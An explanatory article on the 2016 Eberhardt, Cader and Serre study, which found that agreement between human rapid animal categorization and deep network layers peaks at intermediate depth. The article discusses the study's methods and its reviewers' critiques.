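# "How Deep Is the Feature Analysis Underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?": the 2016 study by Eberhardt, Cader and Serre

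## Rapid categorization and the question of depth

Rapid visual categorization is a laboratory task in which an experimenter flashes a picture for a few hundredths of a second and the viewer must say at once what kind of thing it shows. Viewers are usually asked whether the picture contains an animal. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the task to find out how much the visual system can extract from a glimpse, before the eyes have time to move. In the four years before 2016, artificial neural networks for recognizing objects became much more accurate and much deeper, meaning that they passed an image through more successive stages, or layers. It was unclear whether they had also become better models of human vision. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016), by Eberhardt, Cader and Serre of Brown University, compared 281 people with three of these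 networks on the task. The networks agreed with people best at their intermediate layers, although their accuracy kept rising up to the highest layers.

### What a glimpse isolates

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot introduced the animal task in 1996. They flashed photographs of natural scenes for 20 milliseconds (ms) and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. The task is difficult because the animal may be a fish, a bird or a snake, near or far, facing any way, and the viewer does not know in advance which. People still get more than nine pictures in ten right when nothing follows the flash, and their earliest reliable responses come about 250 ms after the picture appears, including the time it takes to move the hand.

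Such speed leaves little time for elaborate processing. Object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Neurons further along the chain respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complicated shapes. In *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, VanRullen (2008) notes that in monkeys, neurons at the far end begin to respond selectively about 100 ms after a picture appears, and that up to ten synaptic stages separate them from the retina. That allows each stage 10 to 20 ms at most, enough for most neurons to fire once. Signals can therefore travel up the chain but hardly have time to come back down. The first upward pass, before feedback from higher areas arrives, is called the feedforward sweep. Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013) report in *How plausible is a subcortical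 account of rapid visual recognition?* that several researchers have suggested one such sweep may be enough for basic object recognition.

Electrodes on the human scalp pick up a difference between animal and non-animal pictures at about 150 ms. This signal could reflect physical differences between the two sets of photographs rather than recognition of animals. VanRullen describes an experiment that tested this by having people respond to animals and ignore vehicles in some blocks, and do the reverse in others. The same animal photographs therefore served both as targets and as pictures to ignore. The signals for identical pictures still differed at about 150 ms depending on the task, which means that by then they reflected something about the viewer's decision.

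Brain activity outlasts a briefly flashed picture, so a brief flash alone does not isolate the sweep. Experimenters therefore either demand an answer so quickly that only early signals can contribute, or show a mask, a second image that replaces the picture and disrupts further processing of it. If the fastest responses come from a single upward pass, signals from the mask should never catch up with those from the picture, and the mask should not affect those responses. VanRullen and Christof Koch tested this by flashing a P for 26 ms and then an R or a B for another 26 ms, and asking people to respond only to P. People consciously saw only the second letter. Yet for roughly the first 25 ms in which responses were selective at all, they responded as they did to an unmasked P.

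This is good evidence that the earliest answers depend on the earliest input, but weaker evidence that no feedback takes part, because the "mostly feedforward" account is inferred from timing. In *Fast ventral stream neural activity enables rapid visual categorization*, Cauchoix, Crouzet and colleagues (2015) recorded from electrodes over V4 and the neighbouring inferotemporal cortex in two macaques doing the animal task. A simple classifier could tell animal from non-animal trials within 100 ms, and a mask that arrived 50 ms after the picture did not change the signal until about 130 ms. The mask therefore did not affect the early part of the signal, but Cauchoix and colleagues note that a fast feedback loop could still have operated in that time.

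The task also shows which pictures people get wrong, which is more useful than an accuracy figure. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that errors cluster on particular pictures, with some misclassified by a large share of viewers and others by almost nobody, whereas accidental key presses would spread errors evenly. A viewer who relied on the outline of a four-legged body, for example, would tend to miss snakes, and so would anyone else who relied on it. The pattern of errors therefore reflects the visual strategy, meaning the features on which the decision is based, and can be used to compare otherwise very different systems.

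Cauchoix and colleagues used it to compare humans and monkeys. They gave each image an "animalness" score, the share of viewers who called it an animal, whether or not it showed one. The scores of 22 people and of the two monkeys shared 73% of their variance (r² = 0.73). This overstates the resemblance, because any two competent viewers will give high scores to animals and low scores to everything else, even if they have no mistakes in common. With accuracy factored out, r² fell to 0.33. Between the two monkeys, r² was 0.67 before this correction and 0.32 after it, so a monkey resembled people about as closely as it resembled the other monkey.

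### A model of the sweep

If rapid categorization relies on a single upward pass through the visual system, a model with no feedback should reproduce both people's accuracy and their errors. Thomas Serre had tested this at MIT nine years before the Brown study, in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007). The model in that paper extends an idea that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel drew from recordings of cells in V1. The cells they called simple respond to an edge at one orientation in one place, while those they called complex respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. The model repeats this pairing several times, up to the inferotemporal cortex.

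A simple unit has a preferred pattern of inputs, $w$, and its response $y$ falls off as the actual input $x$ departs from it:

$$y = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (w_j - x_j)^2\right)$$

The response is 1 for a perfect match, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it drops. A complex unit takes the outputs of several simple units that share a preferred pattern but differ slightly in position or size, and passes on the largest:

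$$y = \max_j x_j$$

Tuning makes the model selective, and taking the maximum makes it tolerant of shifts and changes of size. Alternating the two produces units that respond to increasingly complicated shapes, with responses that depend less on where the shapes are. The first stage detects bars and edges at four orientations. The next simple units combine edges into corners and pieces of contour, and this process continues up through levels that represent V2, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex in the model. The full model has about ten million units.

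Serre and colleagues set the lowest levels to match measurements of real V1 cells. The intermediate levels learned their preferred patterns from unlabelled natural images. Only the top of the model learned about animals from labelled examples, and its last step was a linear classifier. They never adjusted a parameter to make the model's answers more like people's. This matters because a model with millions of units could match almost any behaviour if someone tuned it to do so.

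The test used 1,200 grey-level images, half with animals and half without. The animal pictures came in four groups of 150 according to viewing distance: heads, bodies that filled the frame, animals at a middle distance in a scene, and small or grouped animals far away. Each group had its own non-animal pictures at roughly matching distances. Twenty-four observers saw each image for 20 ms, then a blank screen for 30 ms, then a mask of random noise for 80 ms, and pressed a key to indicate whether the image contained an animal. The researchers trained the model's top level on a random half of the images, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

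People were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%. Both did worst on distant animals. For each image, the researchers compared the share of observers who answered "animal" with the share of the model's runs that gave that answer. The correlation was 0.71 for heads, 0.84 for close bodies, 0.71 for animals at middle distance and 0.60 for far animals. When the researchers rotated the images by 90 or 180 degrees, the model performed about as well as people did, without retraining.

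Like the raw comparison between monkeys and people, these correlations are inflated by agreement that arises only because both sides are right most of the time. Cauchoix and colleagues later compared a model of the same kind, HMAX, with their monkeys' answers. For each of the two animals r² was 0.41, but it fell to 0.16 and 0.13 after they factored out accuracy. So the model makes some of the same mistakes as the monkeys, but far from all of them.

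The 2007 study also showed the model's limits. The model predicted well how often people detected animals when the mask appeared 50 to 80 ms after the onset of the picture, but people did better than the model at longer delays. Clutter also made the model much less accurate, and a preliminary version with a top-down "spotlight" of attention did much better on the distant animals. Serre and colleagues offered the model only as a possible account of the first glimpse.

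### Networks with many more layers

Five years later a different kind of system, the convolutional network, became the dominant approach to object recognition. It also passes an image through a series of layers, and its basic operations resemble those of the 2007 model. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input and computes how strongly each local patch matches each filter, which gives a map of where each pattern occurs. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, as the complex units do. The next layer applies its filters to the stack of maps, so it responds to combinations of the patterns below it. The first layers detect edges, later ones detect textures and corners, and eventually layers detect parts of objects. The network usually ends with a few fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and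 the last of these gives a score for each category.

The big difference is in how the models learn. Only the top level of the 2007 model used labels. Training a convolutional network of this kind adjusts the filters in every layer to reduce errors on a huge collection of labelled photographs, without any reference to the brain.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin with AlexNet. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected, with about 60 million adjustable parameters. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford built a family of networks to test the effect of depth alone. They used 3-by-3-pixel filters throughout, compared with 11-by-11 filters in AlexNet's first layer, and accuracy rose as they added layers. The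 Brown study used two of these networks alongside AlexNet: VGG16, with 16 layers, and VGG19, with 19.

By 2016 these networks were no longer deep by the standards of the field. Some of the best performers in the ImageNet contest had about 150 layers, and networks for other recognition contests had 1,000. Eberhardt and colleagues wrote that this exceeded the depth of the visual system by "orders of magnitude", using an estimate of roughly ten processing stages from the 2007 model. VanRullen's count of synapses between retina and temporal cortex is about the same. The phrase is fair for 1,000 layers, but 150 is only about one order of magnitude more than ten. Even so, the newest networks all processed an image in far more successive steps than the feedforward sweep has time for.

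The networks could still be good models of vision, and the evidence then available mostly favoured them. They predicted the activity of neurons in the ventral stream better than earlier models had. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2015) compared eight networks with 26 people on computer-generated pictures of airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. The objects varied in size, position and rotation over seven levels of increasing difficulty. People saw each picture for 25 ms, and a mask appeared 25 ms after it went off. On the hardest pictures with natural backgrounds, two of the eight-layer networks did about as well as people, and the 19-layer network did better. A version of HMAX did barely better than guessing, which Kheradpisheh and colleagues attributed mainly to its lack of purposeful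 learning.

The networks and people also made broadly similar errors. The researchers counted how often each category was mistaken for each of the others, and on this measure three of the networks were hard to distinguish from individual people. The resemblance to people generally increased in higher layers. A finer comparison tested whether pairs of images that were alike for people were also alike inside the network, and it gave correlations of only about 0.2 for the best networks. Oddly, the most accurate of the eight- and nine-layer networks did not have the most human-like representations.

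Counting confusions between five categories gives only a coarse comparison, because two systems can mistake ships for airplanes equally often without ever failing on the same ship. Testing whether networks decide as people do at a glance requires comparing their responses to each photograph, separately for each layer. If greater depth brings a network closer to human vision, its agreement with people should rise along with its accuracy through the last layer. If agreement stops rising earlier, the later layers are computing something that people do not use when they answer quickly. Eberhardt and colleagues tested which was true and asked whether networks had "become too deep" to model fast human vision.

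## The experiment: 281 people and three networks

Comparing people with networks picture by picture requires photographs that people often get wrong, and enough viewers per photograph to tell whether errors come from a hard picture or from unlucky guesses. Eberhardt and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet, the labelled collection used in the contest that AlexNet won. They recruited viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

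### The pictures and the viewers

The photographs came from 14 broad branches of ImageNet's category tree. Eight branches held animals (invertebrates, birds, amphibians, fish, reptiles and mammals, with separate branches for cats and dogs). The other six held things such as buildings, instruments, plants and geological formations. The researchers balanced the numbers across the everyday categories within these branches to reduce the biases of pictures gathered from the Internet. They also tried to remove easy clues by discarding pictures of objects on plain white backgrounds, converting everything to greyscale and evening out the illumination. Then they checked the pictures by hand and dropped about 17% of them because they were mislabelled or showed a person.

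They built seven sets of 300 pictures from the rest. Each set had 150 animals, half of them mammals, and 150 non-animals, half of them artificial objects and half natural scenes. 204 people took part in the main experiment, which used six of the sets (1,800 pictures). The other 77 people saw the seventh set in a control experiment on response time.

A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid $4. On each trial, a cross appeared on a white screen for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and then a picture flashed for 50 ms. The viewer pressed S or L to answer "animal" or "not animal", with the keys assigned at random for each person. Anyone who had not answered within 500 ms saw a message to respond faster. Viewers first practised on slower trials, with feedback on their answers. After that, the only feedback was their accuracy at the end of each block of 50 pictures.

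The researchers did not show a mask after the picture, because a mask can interfere with some kinds of picture more than others, which would have distorted the pattern of errors they wanted to measure. They relied on the deadline to keep later processing out of the answers, and one of the paper's reviewers questioned this choice.

Participants used their own computers, and a web browser may not show a 50 ms picture for exactly 50 ms. The researchers therefore turned every trial into a short video, loaded it in advance and checked the display with a light sensor on several machines. The timing was accurate to about 10 ms. They had less control over how large the picture appeared, which they estimated at 5 to 11 degrees of visual angle depending on the screen and seating. In the 2007 laboratory experiment by Serre and colleagues, it was about 7 degrees for everyone.

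Viewers in the main experiment were right 77.4% of the time, close to the 80% accuracy of observers in the 2007 study, who saw different pictures and a mask. Correct responses took 429 ms on average. The accuracy figure excludes the 13.7% of trials in which viewers missed the deadline.

The researchers also estimated the shortest time in which people could do the task. They sorted each person's answers into 20 ms bins by reaction time and found the first bin in which correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones. The median across people was 370 ms, well above the roughly 250 ms found in earlier experiments on animal categorization. Part of the gap is probably because each person saw only 300 pictures, so a 20 ms bin holds few answers and correct ones need a large majority for the difference to be significant.

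Accuracy mixes two things: how well people can tell the two kinds of picture apart, and how ready they are to answer "animal" when unsure. Someone who always answers "animal" gets every animal right and everything else wrong. Psychologists separate ability from bias with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of animal pictures the viewer calls animals, and $F$ is the share of non-animal pictures the viewer calls animals. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A viewer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discrimination.

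Eberhardt and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.06, which is lower than their accuracy figure implies. An unbiased viewer who is right 77.4% of the time has $H = 0.774$ and $F = 0.226$, which gives a d′ of about 1.50. A biased viewer with the same accuracy would have an even higher d′. Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes from the University of Birmingham, gives a second formula for tasks in which the viewer sees both a target and a non-target and must say which was which. It divides the result by √2, and 1.50 divided by √2 is 1.06. Georgeson notes that researchers quite often mistake tasks with one picture per trial for tasks of this kind, and that may have happened here. If so, 1.50 is the better figure for these viewers. The comparison with the networks does not use d′, so it is unaffected.

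### Getting a score from each layer

For people, a picture's decision score is the share of viewers who answered correctly. If the 204 people were split evenly over the six sets, each picture had 34 viewers, minus those who answered too late. A network gives the same answer every time it is given the same picture, so the researchers needed another measure of how easy the picture was for each layer of the network.

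The researchers started with pretrained versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. For each picture, every layer of such a network produces a long list of numbers, called features. An early layer of VGG16 produces more than three million of them. The researchers randomly selected 4,096 features from each convolutional layer and used all the features from the fully connected layers.

Next the researchers trained a linear readout, a simple classifier that uses only the features of one layer. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the picture as "animal" if the total is above a threshold. They used a linear support vector machine, trained on 80,000 ImageNet pictures. Its weights are chosen to leave the widest possible gap between the two kinds of picture, while allowing some training pictures to fall on the wrong side. Logistic regression, another linear method,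 gave similar results. They chose a simple readout because it cannot compute complicated combinations of features. If it does well, the layer must already have made animals easy to separate from everything else.

If each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the readout divides that space with a flat boundary. A picture far from the boundary is a clear case, and a picture close to it could almost have gone the other way. The network's decision score is this distance, with a plus sign if the picture is on the correct side and a minus sign if it is on the wrong side. For a picture with features $x$,

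$$s = \frac{y\,(w \cdot x + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $w$ holds the readout's weights, $b$ sets the threshold, and $y$ is +1 for an animal and −1 for anything else.

One score is a percentage and the other a distance, so Eberhardt and colleagues compared only the order of the pictures. They ranked the 1,800 pictures from easiest to hardest for people, ranked them again for the layer, and computed Spearman's rho, a rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They then did the same for the other layers of each network.

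To see how much the correlation depended on who happened to take part, they drew 180 participants at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and recalculated it. They did this 300 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

### Accuracy keeps rising and agreement does not

Accuracy rose almost in a straight line from the lowest layers to the highest in all three networks, and all three ended up more accurate than people. The top layer of VGG16 was right 95.0% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of VGG16 by continuing its training on the animal task itself, which raised its accuracy to 97.0%. A reviewer of the study said the networks overtook people about 30% of the way up their layers.

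The rise in accuracy is unsurprising. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced readouts of this kind as a general tool for inspecting networks, reports the same steady improvement from layer to layer. It attributes this to training, which forces the last layer to make the categories linearly separable and indirectly brings the layers below progressively closer to that. A readout from a higher layer should therefore do better whether or not the network resembles a human viewer.

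Agreement with people also rose at first, but then fell. In the fine-tuned VGG16 it peaked at 0.383 (give or take 0.026) in conv5_2, the second layer in the fifth and last group of convolutional layers and the twelfth of the network's 16 layers. One more convolutional layer and three fully connected layers come after it. Across those four layers, the network's accuracy rises or holds steady, while its ranking of pictures from easy to hard becomes less like the human ranking.

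The same thing happened in the other networks. They were a useful check because Eberhardt and colleagues had analysed only one network when they first presented the result at a workshop in May 2016. In all of them, the fall began at a relative depth (a layer's position divided by the total number of layers) of around 70%. That point comes between the fifth and sixth layers of AlexNet and at about the thirteenth layer of VGG19. The location is approximate, especially in AlexNet, which has only eight layers.

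A correlation of 0.383 is modest, but even people do not agree with each other perfectly. To estimate how high the correlation could reasonably go, the researchers compared pairs of their randomly drawn groups of participants and found an average correlation of 0.74. This measures agreement between averages over large groups, and two individuals would agree much less. It is also somewhat inflated, because both groups in a pair came from the same pool and shared many members. Still, the best layer reached only about half of 0.74, so even that layer missed most of what made a picture hard for people.

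The researchers also picked out pictures on which people disagreed with VGG16, using the second of the network's three fully connected layers. The network usually did better on long thin animals such as snakes and worms, on camouflaged animals, and on things in unusual surroundings. People did better on typical pictures, such as a cat looking straight at the camera. This would make sense if people rely at a glance on a familiar face or body shape, which a snake lacks and camouflage hides. But these are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how much of the overall disagreement such pictures account for.

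### Why the same layer scores 0.383 or 0.829

The paper gives a second correlation for conv5_2, 0.829, which is more than twice the first. Both correlations use the same people, pictures and layer, but their scores measure different things.

The 0.383 comes from the correctness scores described above, while the 0.829 comes from scores that measure how strongly a picture counts as an animal. For people, this is the share who answered "animal", whatever the picture showed. For the network, it is the distance from the boundary, positive on the animal side and negative on the other. Only non-animal pictures score differently under the two systems. If 94% of viewers correctly reject a chair, its correctness score is 94%, but its "animal" score is 6%.

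A small example shows how much this matters. All the numbers in the table are made up, but they were chosen to give results close to the published ones.

| Invented picture | People: % correct | Network: distance, plus = correct | People: % answering "animal" | Network: distance, plus = animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | 97 | 1.7 | 97 | 1.7 |
| Bird | 88 | 1.5 | 88 | 1.5 |
| Snake | 60 | 2.4 | 60 | 2.4 |
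| Driftwood | 55 | 0.4 | 45 | −0.4 |
| Mountain | 82 | 1.1 | 18 | −1.1 |
| Chair | 94 | 2.1 | 6 | −2.1 |

When no two pictures have the same score, Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $d$ is the difference between a picture's two ranks.

The first comparison is of correctness. From easiest to hardest, the order for people is cat, chair, bird, mountain, snake, driftwood. For the network it is snake, chair, cat, bird, mountain, driftwood. The snake is fifth for people and first for the network, which adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences. The cat adds 4, and the bird and the mountain add 1 each. The total is 22, so rho is 0.371.

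If we instead rank the same answers by how strongly each picture counts as an animal, the order is cat, bird, snake, driftwood, mountain, chair for people and snake, cat, bird, driftwood, mountain, chair for the network. The snake's rank differs by only two places between the lists, because the chair and the mountain, which people also found easier than the snake, are now at the bottom of both. The squared rank differences add up to 6, and rho is 0.829.

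The answers in the example are the same for both figures, but the second is higher because it also includes the two sides' agreement in ranking the three animals above the three non-animals. Cauchoix and colleagues factored out this kind of agreement when they compared monkeys with people. It can raise the correlation a lot. Suppose two systems rank many pictures, half of them animals, and both put every animal above every non-animal but order the pictures within each group in unrelated ways. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.75, because three quarters of the variation in ranks lies between the top half and the bottom half. Real viewers do not separate the groups perfectly, so the effect in the actual experiment was smaller, but it accounts for much of the 0.829.

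The correctness score is therefore the better test of whether the same pictures are hard for a network and for people. Both scores peak at the same layer, but at different heights.

The choice of score does affect comparisons with earlier work. The correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 that Serre and colleagues reported for their 2007 model used the second kind of score. Comparing them with 0.383 would make the older model look far more human-like than VGG16. The more comparable figure is 0.829, which is near the top of the 2007 range. Even this comparison can't show which model is more human-like, because the two experiments used different pictures and the 2016 one did not include the older model.

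### More time to answer

The 500 ms deadline alone could have produced the result. People may rely on intermediate features only because they have to answer before the later stages of the visual system have finished. With more time, their answers might agree better with the higher layers of a network.

The 77 people in the control experiment did the task under deadlines of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ms, with two blocks of 50 pictures for each. (The final paper gives the longest deadline as 1,500 ms in its methods and 2,000 ms in its results, while an earlier version by Eberhardt and colleagues gives 2,000 ms in both places.) Accuracy rose from 74% at 500 ms to 84% at 1,000 ms, and stayed at about 84% with the longest deadline.

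The pattern across layers did not change when people had longer to answer. Agreement with the networks rose slightly for intermediate and higher layers alike. If slower answers drew on something like the networks' last layers, agreement with those layers should have risen more than agreement with the other layers. This counts against that idea, but not very strongly, because the result comes from a single set of 300 pictures and each picture was still shown for only 50 ms.

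Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that recurrent processing, in which signals loop within a visual area or return to it from higher ones, might explain the extra ten percentage points of accuracy. The brain could do more computation with the same few stages by using them for longer. None of the three networks has such loops, so the experiment could not test this explanation.

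## What the peak at intermediate layers can and cannot show

Eberhardt and colleagues concluded that people may rely on "visual features of intermediate complexity" when they categorize at a glance. The reasoning is that features grow more complex from one layer to the next and a readout's errors depend on the features it receives, so the layer whose errors look most like people's should have the most human-like features. This inference could be wrong because a layer's number may be a poor measure of complexity, the best-matching layer may still match badly, or people's errors may have causes unrelated to features, such as a hurried key press.

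NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, published five anonymous reviews of it, and the reviewers raised most of these problems. Eberhardt and colleagues had posted a preprint in June 2016, six months before the conference. The final text differs from the preprint on several points the reviewers criticized.

### Relative and absolute depth

In the preprint, Eberhardt and colleagues wrote that agreement peaked after about ten layers of VGG16, which "seems consistent with" the number of processing stages in the ventral stream. Two reviewers objected. Ten is only approximate, since the best layer, conv5_2, is the twelfth. More importantly, the peak moves with the size of the network. Agreement starts to fall about 70% of the way up each network, which is before the sixth layer in AlexNet but around the thirteenth in VGG19. If the peak reflected the number of stages in the brain, it should come at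 the same layer number in every network. Instead, choosing a different network can give almost any number, and a 14-layer one would give ten.

One reviewer asked what would happen in a network with about 150 layers, like the best ones in the ImageNet contest at the time. The peak would be near layer 105 under the 70% rule, but near layer 10 if it matches the depth of a ten-stage brain. The study included no network deep enough to distinguish these predictions. The published version keeps the remark that others have estimated the ventral stream at about ten stages, but drops the claim that the result agrees with this estimate.

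Another reviewer pointed out that relative depth makes sense only if the features 70% of the way up a small network resemble those 70% of the way up a large one, and asked to see the two compared. The paper has no such comparison. Layers differ in how much processing they do. A unit in AlexNet's first layer takes in a patch 11 pixels wide, and no unit in VGG16 takes in a patch that wide until the fourth layer. The layers above the 70% mark are alike, though, in being close to the output, where training pushes features towards the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

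### Are the last layers the problem?

This suggests that the mismatch may come mainly from the fully connected layers at the end of the networks, rather than from people using simpler features than deep networks in general. All three networks have three of these layers, which sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, many of which are dog breeds. Features that separate one terrier from another are of little use for deciding whether a picture contains an animal, and people under time pressure may have nothing like them.

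AlexNet fits this reading well, because its fall begins between the fifth and sixth layers, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017) reports that convolutional layers corresponded better to descriptions of objects by their features, and fully connected layers to descriptions by category.

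The two VGG networks fit less well. In VGG16 one convolutional layer remains after the peak, and in VGG19 the fall seems to start about three layers before the convolutional part ends. But this evidence is weak, because Eberhardt and colleagues give a number only for the peak, and the curves they plot are smooth polynomials fitted to the layers. Such a curve would turn a sudden drop at the first fully connected layer into a gentle decline that starts earlier, so most of the fall could still come from the last three layers.

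A reviewer raised another possible difference in how the readouts treat these layers. The researchers took 4,096 features from every convolutional layer regardless of its size, so they covered the higher layers more completely. The sample included 0.13% of the features in VGG16's first layer and about 4% in conv5_2, while the readouts from the fully connected layers used every feature. The final paper keeps the fixed sample and does not discuss the issue.

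I doubt that a small sample could cause the fall in agreement, since it should make a readout less accurate and its scores noisier, which would lower agreement in the early layers.

It may therefore have exaggerated the rise, but it can hardly explain a decline in the layers it covers best. It also treats conv5_2 and the next layer alike, because they have the same number of features.

Other evidence counts against blaming the fully connected layers. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) compared the layers of an eight-layer network with activity in the human inferotemporal cortex. The best match was layer 7, which is fully connected. But the study used only 96 pictures, all of objects on plain backgrounds, and it measured brain activity rather than rapid decisions.

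Kheradpisheh and colleagues come closer to contradicting the Brown result, because they also compared layers with people's quick answers and used a mask. In VGG19, the last three layers they tested, the top convolutional layer and two fully connected ones, were the most like people. Their measure favours such layers to some extent. It describes each picture by the share of viewers who chose each of five categories, so two cars that everybody recognizes get the same description, and any layer that separates the categories well will tend to match people's answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Brown study's more lenient score, which reached 0.829, peaked at the same layer as the strict one.

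The pictures probably matter too. With Kheradpisheh and colleagues' pictures, most of the networks classified objects best from the second layer when the viewpoint hardly varied and the background was natural, but they needed the top layers when the viewpoint varied a lot. The layer that best matches people may likewise depend on how much the objects in a test vary.

### How much the agreement is worth

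One reviewer doubted that a correlation of about 0.35 could reveal anything about the features people use. The published peak is 0.383, and a later study offers a way to put that in perspective. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected more than a million trials from 1,472 people and five macaques. Each trial showed an object for 100 ms and then offered a choice between two objects. The researchers corrected the correlation between a model's scores and people's for noise:

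$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}$$

Here $\rho(m,h)$ is the correlation between model and human scores, and the other two terms measure how consistent each set of scores is across two halves of the data. A perfect model of people would score 1 regardless of how noisy the data were.

A network that always gives the same answer to the same picture has $\rho(m,m) = 1$, so the correction depends only on the agreement between groups of people, which was 0.74 in the Brown study. This raises the study's peak from 0.383 to 0.383/√0.74, or about 0.45. The true value is probably a little higher, because the 0.74 is somewhat inflated. In the experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues, the best network scored 0.62, the monkeys 0.77 and a separate group of five people 0.96. These figures are only roughly comparable with 0.45, since the tasks differ and Rajalingham and colleagues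 first subtracted each object's average difficulty. But both studies found that networks fail to capture much of what makes one picture harder than another.

Rajalingham and colleagues also showed why coarser comparisons had missed this. When they looked only at which objects were hard to recognize or easily confused, the networks were about as human-like as the monkeys. The difference appeared when they compared performance on individual pictures, and it remained when they changed the type of classifier, imitated the eye's sharper central vision or trained the network on pictures like those in the test.

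Another study's results do not support the idea that networks had become too deep. Among the architectures it tested, the more accurate ones agreed better with people picture by picture (r = 0.97). But it took readouts only from the layer just below the output, so it could not show whether a lower layer would have agreed better with people. Agreement could fall towards the top of each network and still be higher in more accurate networks.

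### Accuracy without agreement

Two reviewers also noticed that the networks reach human accuracy about 30% of the way up, but their agreement with human decisions peaks at 70% or more. In VGG16, these points are roughly the fifth and twelfth layers. If people relied on features like those in the twelfth layer, it is unclear why they were less accurate than a classifier using that layer's output.

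The paper does not explain this, but a plausible reason is that people lose accuracy because they see the picture for only 50 ms, their attention wanders, and they sometimes hit the wrong key, none of which affects a network. Someone with good features could therefore be only as accurate as a readout from much poorer ones. One of the reviewers suggested that the gap would narrow if people had more time. If a network's accuracy rises in a straight line from the human level at 30% of its depth, it reaches 84%, people's accuracy with a longer deadline, a little over halfway up the network. Extra time would then close only part of the gap.

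In *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, Jérémie and Perrinet (2022) showed that detecting animals requires little depth. They removed VGG16's convolutional layers one by one from the top and retrained the rest to detect animals. Accuracy stayed close to that of the 2007 model and dropped slightly only when nine or more of the 13 layers were gone. They also cut pictures into square patches and shuffled them. The networks still performed well with patches of 64 pixels or more but did much worse with 32-pixel patches, which suggests that they relied on pieces of about 64 pixels rather than on the outline of the whole animal.

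The shorter networks were less tolerant of rotation. The full network averaged 91% on rotated pictures, while the network without its top eight convolutional layers averaged 73%. People detect animals well in rotated pictures. A shallow network can therefore match people's accuracy on upright pictures without processing them as people do. This weakens the case for placing human vision at the 30% mark.

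Higher layers respond to more complicated patterns and are also more invariant, meaning that their responses change less when an object moves, turns or changes size. In the published paper, but not in the preprint, Eberhardt and colleagues say that either property might explain why agreement peaks where it does. The rotation results suggest that people's quick answers draw on features with a good deal of invariance, but they do not show why agreement drops after the twelfth layer, where both properties may still be increasing.

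### Later comparisons, layer by layer

More recent studies have found the best match with people at different depths, depending on the task. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, provide the clearest support for intermediate layers. They scanned the brains of 29 people looking at 60 scenes and trained a classifier to distinguish scene categories using the brain activity. Other people categorized scenes faster when the activity for those scenes lay further from the classifier's boundary. Intermediate layers of neural networks best accounted for this link, both when people sorted scenes into man-made and natural and when they looked for a specific category such as beaches. The scenes stayed on the screen for 500 ms, ten times as long as the pictures in the Brown study.

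By contrast, *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior* (2022) reports that reaction times to objects that tend to occur together correlated only with the later layers of VGG16, and weakly (around −0.25). The later layers' better performance is not surprising, because such a task depends on knowing what things are and where they belong.

A decline towards the output also occurs in newer networks. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared how eleven vision models and people group colours, and nine models became less human-like towards the output. The two exceptions had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. This fits the idea that the decline depends on what a network learns to do as well as on its depth, although grouping colours is a very different task from recognizing animals.

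Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, question the search for a single best layer. They studied transformers, the type of network used in current language models, including two image classifiers. Adding measures of how a model's answer changed from layer to layer improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over those based on the final layer or a middle layer. If that holds for the animal task, the peak at conv5_2 leaves out useful information about how the network reached its answer.

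### What extra time buys

The control experiment did not establish how people gain accuracy from a longer deadline. Eberhardt and colleagues consider two explanations. With more time, people may use higher stages of the ventral stream, or they may use the same stages for longer through recurrent processing.

Agreement rose slightly for both intermediate and higher layers, which counts against the first explanation. This is not evidence for the second explanation, which makes no clear prediction about networks without loops. A more mundane possibility is that people with more time press the wrong key less often, which makes their scores less noisy and slightly raises agreement with every layer.

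Kreiman and Serre (2020), in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, nevertheless favour recurrence. They take the 2016 result to suggest that people adjust the depth of processing "through time via recurrent processes". They also explain that recurrence is hard to distinguish from feedforward depth, because one recurrent layer that runs for $N$ steps does the same computation as a feedforward network of $N+1$ layers that all use the same weights. For a brain, recurrence needs fewer cells and less wiring, and it allows more steps for a hard picture than for an easy one.

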